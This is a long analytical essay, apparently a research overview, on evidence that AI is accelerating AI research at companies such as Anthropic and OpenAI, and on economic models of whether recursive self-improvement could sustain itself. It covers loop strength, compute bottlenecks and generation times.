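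The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Anthropic does research. It also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. When AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's engineers had already tuned, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The comparison between models is more useful because both started from the same code. It shows a very large improvement within a year at one kind of well-defined experiment.

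Anthropic's engineers also merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The figure also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes made its system more reliable without freeing four years of anyone's time for research.

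OpenAI measures how often its agents complete a researcher's task without help, which is closer to everyday research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

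In September 2026, Naam used earlier figures from OpenAI to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Through July, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, while Mythos Preview had reached it on three-hour tasks in METR's coding benchmark. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. The later figures show that agents have improved, but they still fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

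The results also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. By Amdahl's law, the jobs that agents do badly will increasingly determine the uplift. But a success rate doesn't convert directly into an uplift, because a researcher may save hours by repairing a failed attempt or lose an hour checking a successful one.

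### Whether AI models are improving faster

If AI has sped up AI research a lot, AI models should be improving faster than before. Measuring their rate of improvement doesn't rely on self-reports or require anyone to work without AI. It also counts only work that improves a model, so producing unnecessary charts would not affect the result.

The usual measure of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organization that compiles it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen rapidly and steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

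On Anthropic's own version of the index, the first sign of a speed-up came from a single model, Mythos Preview. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above the trend. With so few models, the estimate also depended on when the analysts assumed the speed-up began. Progress had become 1.9 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it began one model later.

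Better evidence came in the autumn from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but the newer unreleased models do not fit that reading.

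A faster rise could have causes other than AI help. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used for training, does not explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

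According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet contribute substantially on its own to the most important stages of training. So most of the acceleration came from people working with AI.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic may be ahead of its rivals, or they may have unreleased models that would raise the figure. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and AI-assisted research may improve models most on such tasks. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

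One reason to take the result seriously is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who makes forecasts about AI, had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

A crude calculation suggests that a near doubling of progress conflicts less than it appears to with staff feeling 12 times as productive. Exaggeration probably explains some of the gap, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI help does not multiply that. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for work other than final training runs. Economists often assume that if an input accounts for a third of spending, 1% more of it yields about a third of a percent more output. If that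 held for large increases, staff who were 12 times as productive would speed up research by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3 times, and staff who were four times as productive would speed it up about 1.6 times.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's formal test for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

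In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for its research staff. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September report on Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and at about 1.7 in a later report on a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

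Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The wording partly supports her, because a doubling the company expects counts as well as one it has observed. But METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the observed multiple could be below or above two. AI may also have helped during the comparison period. If so, the rate before AI contributed much was lower, and the true multiple is higher than 1.9.

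AI research at Anthropic has likely sped up, mainly because of AI. The evidence does not yet show that its pace has doubled, or that the rest of the industry has sped up as much.

### The missing experiment

The best way to measure the uplift would be a randomized trial inside an AI company, on the company's own research. METR's pilot suggests how to run one. The company would randomly assign some teams the newest model and others an older one for several months, and give every team the same computing power. It would then compare how much each team had improved its models, rather than how much code the team had written or how fast its members felt they were working. Because the teams could choose their own projects, the result would cover open-ended research as well as tasks with a score.

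Such a trial would be disruptive, since half of the teams would have to work without the best tool available. As a less disruptive substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would indicate how much a shortage of computing power would hold back a team whose members have become more productive. METR also recommends asking managers, who may have a less biased view of the gains than the people using the tools.

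Companies could also publish how much computing power they used to train each model. Outsiders have had only uncertain estimates since 2024, so they cannot reliably tell whether a new model is better because of improved algorithms or a larger training run.

Finally, companies could record where their ideas come from. OpenAI has begun to do this by interviewing its researchers. Infobae reports that those who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

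## When the improvement would sustain itself

Even an uplift much larger than Anthropic's would not produce a runaway if it stayed constant, because it would work like a one-off increase in staff. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of further improvements slows it down.

### AI researchers in Jones's equation

Jones's equation can express this balance. It gives the speed at which the stock of ideas, A, rises when L researchers work on it:

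dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

As before, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ allows for duplicated work, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Following recent work by economists, Ord supposes that AI systems do all the research and that A stands for their algorithmic efficiency. If a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, for running AI researchers, and twice the efficiency lets it run twice as many, then:

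L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, is the *loop strength*, the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic progress rises when efficiency rises by 1%. With human researchers, the exponent was only 1 − β because better algorithms did not create more people, and replacing those people with software adds λ.

The threshold is a loop strength of 1, because when A is 1% larger, it has to rise 1% faster to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If the loop strength is more than 1, which means λ is larger than β, the percentage rate keeps rising.

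Tom Davidson and his co-authors use the letter *r* for λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ord uses *r* for the loop strength instead. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their other values differ.

Whether the improvement would sustain itself depends heavily on β. With λ at 1, the loop strength is 1.8 if ideas in AI get harder to find as slowly as ideas for denser chips (β = 0.2), but −1 if they get harder to find as quickly as ideas in the US economy as a whole (β = 3). In the second case, each doubling of efficiency would take a fully automated laboratory four times as long as the one before.

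### Three loops compared

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − loop strength) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, small differences in loop strength soon lead to very different results:

| Loop strength | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | Infinite, on paper |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | About 1,000-fold |
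| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | About 95-fold |

If the loop strength stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. No real system will achieve this, because its loop strength will not stay constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a field whose opportunities run out as it approaches a limit. Progress may accelerate by itself for a while, but this must end as the remaining improvements become too hard to find. A new scientific idea could move the limit and restart the acceleration.

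Progress can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, the fourth 3, and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months. Each doubling is faster than the last, yet together they take infinitely long. Ord shows that some equations produce this kind of growth, where the loop strength stays above 1 but keeps falling towards 1.

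### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and will soon be able to run millions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the November 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work faster and never stop.

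The number of useful researchers might be much smaller at first, because recent models do better when they use more computing power to think about a problem. Eth and Davidson point out that if an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

But whether the workforce grows 50-fold or a million-fold, the increase happens only once. In the equation, it raises L without changing λ or β, so progress gets faster but the loop strength stays the same. Whether progress then slows down still depends on whether each doubling of efficiency needs more than twice as much research as the last. If it does, an automated laboratory slows down after the initial jump, just as a human one would after doubling its staff overnight.

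A self-improvement loop that is slowing down may still achieve a great deal. Eth and Davidson imagine that automation cuts the doubling time to one month, but that each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.6. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so in less than a year the same chips can do about 30 times as much AI work. Full automation could therefore carry machine intelligence far beyond ours even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

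Fast progress does not prove that the loop is strong. In the model in *Recursive Criticality*, more computing power or more people can speed up progress without bringing the loop closer to the threshold. A loop can also pass the threshold while progress is still slow, and its acceleration might at first be too small to notice. To tell whether a loop has passed the threshold, observers would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps build the next, and how much harder the next has become to build.

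### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate λ/β before anyone automates AI research, because it describes how much progress a given amount of research buys, whoever does the work. Eth and Davidson collect five estimates by Epoch AI, which compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The last column below converts them into loop strengths, assuming that AI does all the research and λ is 1:

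| Field | λ/β | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Four of the five are above the threshold. If λ is less than 1, each loop strength moves closer to 1 without crossing it. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, but λ/β there ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the loop strength could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.6. They add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models.

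These figures probably overstate the loop's strength because researchers are the only input they include. In most of these fields, the computing power available for experiments also grew. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, researchers contributed less than the figures imply, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less too.

As Ord points out, the equation also assumes that AI researchers become cheaper to run but never more intelligent. Gains in intelligence would strengthen the loop, because a smarter researcher might find ideas that no number of copies of the old one would have found. Nobody knows how much that would add, which is a serious gap in a model of an intelligence explosion.

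Economists disagree about how encouraging the record is. According to the same November blog post, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Eth and Davidson also assume that ideas get harder to find. The disagreement is over whether this happens quickly enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour.

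### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work. They measure AI capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much more productive AI research must become for each point a model gains. Their answer follows from three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort, counting both people and chips, has roughly tripled too. So keeping up a steady pace has required twice the effort for each doubling of efficiency.
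2. Doubling efficiency has about the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training, which raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For AI to keep up the pace by itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double the research effort. This works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

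Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They combine this gain with the fourfold productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what the threshold requires.

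Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and both numbers could change substantially. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold for the whole process. The threshold rises to about 18% per point at 2.5-fold growth and falls to about 7% at tenfold, where the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

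Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that 1.7 times would be enough. Two changes of assumption are sufficient to get from one answer to the other:

- **How much of research is labour.** Cunningham and colleagues' 9% treats a fourfold gain for engineers as a fourfold gain in research effort, although they note that the true gain in research is usually smaller. If labour counts for a third of the effort and computing power for the rest, effort rises only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger.
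- **How large the uplift is.** Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answer of four is very likely too high. In METR's survey of technical workers, AI raised the value of people's work at most twofold. With that figure, and labour still counting for a third, effort rises by about 1.5% per point, and the loop would have to be more than ten times stronger.

Naam's other evidence supports the same conclusion. He cites the low success rates of OpenAI's agents, and he expects further progress to require ever more computing power and money. He also argued in September that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating, but METR's November report on Anthropic has since weakened that argument.

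METR's report makes it possible to check this without relying on how productive people feel. If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the company's best models have gained at least 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then each point has added no more than about 3% to the speed of progress. That is much closer to Naam's view than to the 9%.

Recent models may have added more than the average. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 in March and 12 in October. If scores rose by about eight points over that period, in line with the industry's trend of 14 points a year, uplift grew by about 14% per point, which is almost the threshold. But this estimate again treats all research as labour. The October answers are also very weak evidence in METR's view, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff gave them casually in polls on Slack.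 The loop is probably still below the threshold, though the margin is uncertain and likely shrinking.

### Whether experiments need more chips

These estimates depend most on the role of computing power. AI can multiply the number of researchers without more chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips to run ten experiments a day. If every idea needs one researcher to think of it and one experiment to test it, a million AI researchers will still test only ten ideas a day. Economists would call labour and computing power *complements* here, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. But the researchers might be able to replace some experiments with thought, by predicting which ideas will fail, catching mistakes before a run starts, or learning more from each result. Labour and computing power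 would then be *substitutes*, and a million researchers would make much faster progress than ten.

Most economists' models fall somewhere between these extremes. If the chips available for experiments are fixed and labour counts for a share *s* of research effort, the loop strength becomes:

1 + sλ − β

With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, about the value for image recognition, the loop strength is 1.3 if only labour matters. If labour counts for a third, it falls to about 0.6. If labour and computing power are strict complements, *s* shrinks towards zero as AI researchers become plentiful, and the loop strength falls to 1 − β. Research would then slow as it would with a fixed number of people.

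Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, and the loop strength is again 1 + λ − β.

This reply works only if experiments of the same kind remain useful. Some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers may have to test them on models nearly as large as the best ones. If a useful experiment always takes, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, better algorithms won't let a company with a fixed stock of chips run more experiments.

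Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies divided their spending between labour and computing power as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with training runs.

The same accounts can support both views. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on people and half on computing power. The next year, computing power costs half as much, and the company spends two-thirds of its budget on it. The company seems to have replaced people with computing power because computing power got cheaper, which would make the two substitutes. But if a useful experiment now takes four times as much computing power as it did the year before, each experiment costs twice as much,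 and the company is spending more on experiments because it cannot do without them. That would make people and computing power complements. The accounts can't be used to tell which is true because they don't record how much computing power a useful experiment took.

Evidence on algorithms gives the pessimists some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) showing that algorithmic efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms help only with more computing power, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods they could not use.

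Another possible explanation is that companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. Researchers who knew their supply of chips was fixed might look for different methods and find them. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve under a limit it has never faced.

### An experiment that could decide

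Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that the dispute needs new data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. It could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people.

Such an experiment might divide comparable teams into four groups. One would work as usual, one would get ten times as much AI labour, one would get ten times as much computing power for experiments, and one would get both. If the extra labour alone made progress much faster, labour could substitute for computing power. If it had almost no effect alone but a large effect when combined with the extra computing power, the two would be complements.

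Testing a tenfold difference in computing power per researcher would be more informative than testing a doubling, because a shortage of chips may appear only when researchers greatly outnumber the experiments they can run. A company could simulate this cheaply by giving some teams a tenth of their usual computing power. It would also have to test the teams' methods on a large model. If methods developed in small experiments failed on the large model, a laboratory could not escape the shortage by making its experiments smaller.

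Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident of this and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

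Even if METR is right, the finding does not show that progress could sustain itself. Anthropic's supply of chips is growing, so a shortage that would stop a laboratory with a fixed supply might not show up. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who think spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities, is driving the gains. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration, but progress might still slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

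### Judgement and data

AI labour may also be a poor substitute for human judgement, since METR found that the most important stages of training still depend on people. By Amdahl's law, if people have to do 5% of the work, research can never go more than 20 times as fast as it would without AI. As the speedup approaches that limit, further improvements in AI add less, and the loop weakens. A loop can pass the threshold while people are still involved, but it can stay above it indefinitely only if AI keeps taking over part of their remaining work.

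Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment at METR which suggests that AI labour already faces something like this. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed for some time. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending on the same agents achieved very little. The result comes from a single run on one task, and a better model might make more progress.

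A shortage of useful training data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training data when answers are easy to check. A model can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass. Answers are harder to check in many other kinds of work, so AI-generated data may be less useful there unless researchers find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples.

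Economists and AI researchers disagree about how serious a shortage of data would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. For example, a company can gain from filtering out poor text only once. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help supply other kinds of data, such as simulated tasks for models to practise on. They also cite an analysis that found that most new algorithms make better use of existing data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

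If AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, the loop might accelerate only a narrow set of abilities. These include making training code more efficient, which the loop depends on to continue. Cunningham and colleagues show that this acceleration could continue without a similar one in the broader abilities that most jobs require. AI systems might become extremely good at mathematics, programming and designing algorithms while improving only gradually at work that takes years to judge. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, so this loop would not be enough to produce one unless the gains spread to other abilities.

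Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by slightly less than half. AI progress would speed up for a while, then stall until someone improved the other process.

### Paying for more chips

AI companies may be able to overcome a shortage of chips or data by buying more with the revenue from their models. Several weak loops can together exceed the threshold even when none does alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues use that condition in their own model.

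Suppose a 1% rise in either algorithmic efficiency or a company's stock of chips speeds up that quantity's growth by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. If the stock of chips stays fixed, the loop strength is 0.7 and algorithmic progress slows down. But if both quantities rise by 1%, the growth of each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for their percentage growth rates to rise. The improvement then sustains itself, because the company no longer depends on outsiders to supply the chips.

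The same arithmetic can apply to a group of companies. *Recursive Criticality* shows that shared papers, tools and staff can make progress across an industry self-sustaining, even if each company's own loop is too weak to sustain itself. An estimate for one company may therefore miss part of the effect.

Part of this loop already exists. Better models bring in more revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending. Their investment counts as an outside input unless better models keep attracting more of it, and investors might stop providing it if they doubted they would earn a return. In the longer run, the whole economy would have to grow fast enough to pay for the chips.

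Money also has to turn into working data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an *Economist* report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

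## How long bootstrapping would take

Data centres are only one of the things that take time. The argument that bootstrapping would take decades runs as follows:

1. Developers have to build, test and put to work each generation of AI before it can help with the next.
2. Computers helped design their successors in the same way, and engineers needed decades to get from hand design to largely automated design.
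3. AI development is the same kind of process.
4. Therefore it will take decades too.

Step 1 is true, but we can't work out the total time from it without knowing how long a generation lasts and how many are needed. Ten generations take five years at six months each, but less than a year at five weeks each.

Step 2 is also true, but much of the roughly 35 years from Cray and Kisch's program to the 486 probably went into writing a separate program for each design task, not into building each computer.

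This makes step 3 the weakest, because one general AI model can take over many tasks at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% within 16 months. But writing code is only part of AI research, and the process might still take decades if AI were slow to learn to choose research questions.

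The argument also conflates the time until AI can build its successor without people with the length of the runaway improvement that might follow. The history of chip design is evidence only about the first period, because computers have never built their successors without people. Someone could consistently expect the first period to last thirty years and the runaway improvement to last one year.

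### Growth in steps

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. Equations like Jones's leave it out by treating progress as continuous, so that even the smallest gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method doesn't speed up research until a company has trained a model with it and put that model to use.

Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

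Ord proves that if capability grows in steps, it cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. A vertical asymptote is a date before which capability passes every finite level. If generations never get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date.

This holds however quickly the gains grow. Suppose every generation takes six months. The first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, the next by 8, and so on:

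| Months since the start | Gain from the latest generation | Capability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2-fold | 2 |
| 12 | 4-fold | 8 |
| 18 | 8-fold | 64 |
| 24 | 16-fold | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32-fold | 32,768 |
| 36 | 64-fold | 2,097,152 |

After three years, capability is about two million times its starting level. After ten years, the multiple has 64 digits, but it is finite then and at every later date. The growth is faster than exponential, because exponential growth would multiply capability by the same factor every six months, whereas here that factor keeps doubling.

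If the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. Total capability then passes every finite level before the year is over, even if each generation adds only one unit. Shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would also be enough, because their sum grows without limit, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would not, because they never add up to more than 2.

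The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the *n*th generation takes 6/*n* months, infinitely many generations take an infinite amount of time, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains.

Growth can be faster than exponential without its rate ever becoming infinite, as the six-month example shows. Ord considers this the normal result of a strong feedback loop whose generation time cannot shrink to zero. In a 2018 blog post, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued that the growth rate of machine intelligence cannot become infinite, and mistakenly inferred from this that growth cannot be faster than exponential.

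A rising growth rate is therefore not a sign of an approaching asymptote. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite.

Ord's result therefore gives little support to people who expect bootstrapping to take decades. It rules out infinite improvement, which hardly anyone expects, but still allows a two-million-fold improvement in three years. In practice, the pace depends on how short a generation can get. If each generation doubles capability, then capability grows 16-fold a year at a minimum generation time of three months. At a minimum of one week, it doubles 52 times a year, or more than a quadrillion-fold.

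Ord thinks there is likely a floor on how short generations can get, so he expects any explosion to go through phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over the work and shortens the generations. Once they reach the floor, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, and it levels off as the remaining improvements run out. He adds that AI research could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

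### What a generation consists of

The steps in building and using a new AI system take very different amounts of time:

| Step | How long it takes now |
|---|---|
| Redesigning the software around a model | Seconds for a single change |
| Experiments | Days for AlphaEvolve's search for a faster kernel, two weeks for 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Training a leading model | Three months or more |
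| Evaluating its research ability | Six days of agent work per question in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, plus grading by experts |
| Putting it to work inside the company | Almost no time |
| Building chip factories and data centres | Years |
| Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades |

The figures for training, internal use and construction come from Chan and colleagues, and those for software changes and chip-printing machines from Ord.

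AI can shorten some of these steps much more than others, so by Amdahl's law the steps it shortens least soon take up most of the time. Suppose a generation takes two months of research, three months of training and one month of evaluation. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the generation shrinks from six months to 4.2. To get it down to a few weeks, the company would have to shorten the training as well.

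Better algorithms can shorten training. If a new method needs a quarter of the computing power, a company can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or a better model in the same time. It can also split the gain, halving the training time and using the rest to train a better model. If every generation brought another fourfold gain and the company always split it this way, a 100-day training run would fall to 50 days, then 25, then 12.5.

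In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 note that Forethought describes as rough, Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would slow a software-driven explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating. In his simulation, retraining made an explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially took 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially took 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasted more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

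Companies don't have to start from scratch every time, either. They can keep improving a model after its main training, as Chan and colleagues point out, though it is unclear how far this can go. They can also start work on the next model before finishing the current one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, less time than a full training run takes. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that design cycles are getting shorter, but gives no figures.

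The fastest loops are the least likely to improve AI much. An agent can rewrite its own tools within seconds, but the tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly.

Collecting data could add a much longer delay. One objection to a fast explosion is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which would take years or decades to gather. Forethought looked for bottlenecks of this sort and doubts that they would stop an explosion from accelerating. The objection is stronger for some fields than others. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can change a training program and quickly see whether the change worked, whereas advances in biology may require slower and more expensive physical tests.

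### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. AI can help build better AI by improving software, chip design or chip production.

The software loop runs on chips that a company already has. Its slowest regular step is training, which better algorithms can shorten, so this loop has the best chance of reaching a generation time of weeks.

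In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories, as Google says AlphaChip has done. AI might cut design time from months to days, but factories still have to make the chips and data centres have to install them. A design that requires a new manufacturing process takes even longer.

In the production loop, AI helps build more factories, machines and power stations. These take years to build, and faster thinking does little to make concrete cure faster or specialized equipment arrive sooner. Robots might shorten construction, but people or other robots would have to build the robots first.

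The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described runaway improvement through faster hardware in 1985, and Ord uses his example to show how a shrinking generation time works. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

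A single fixed delay turns Solomonoff's runaway into ordinary exponential growth. Suppose that doubling computer speed initially takes one year of research, which AI can speed up, and one year of factory work, which it cannot. The first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes 1.5 years, the next 1.25, and later ones slightly more than a year each. After ten years, computers are about 256 times as fast.

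The three loops can also take over from one another. Davidson and colleagues argue that explosions that depend on chip technology and production might start more gradually but could still become very fast. They also argue that these explosions remain possible if a software explosion never happens or soon levels off. AI might therefore improve rapidly for a year on existing chips, slow down for several years while factories catch up, and then speed up again, so people could easily mistake the slowdown for the end of the explosion.

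### Forecasts of the wait and the runaway

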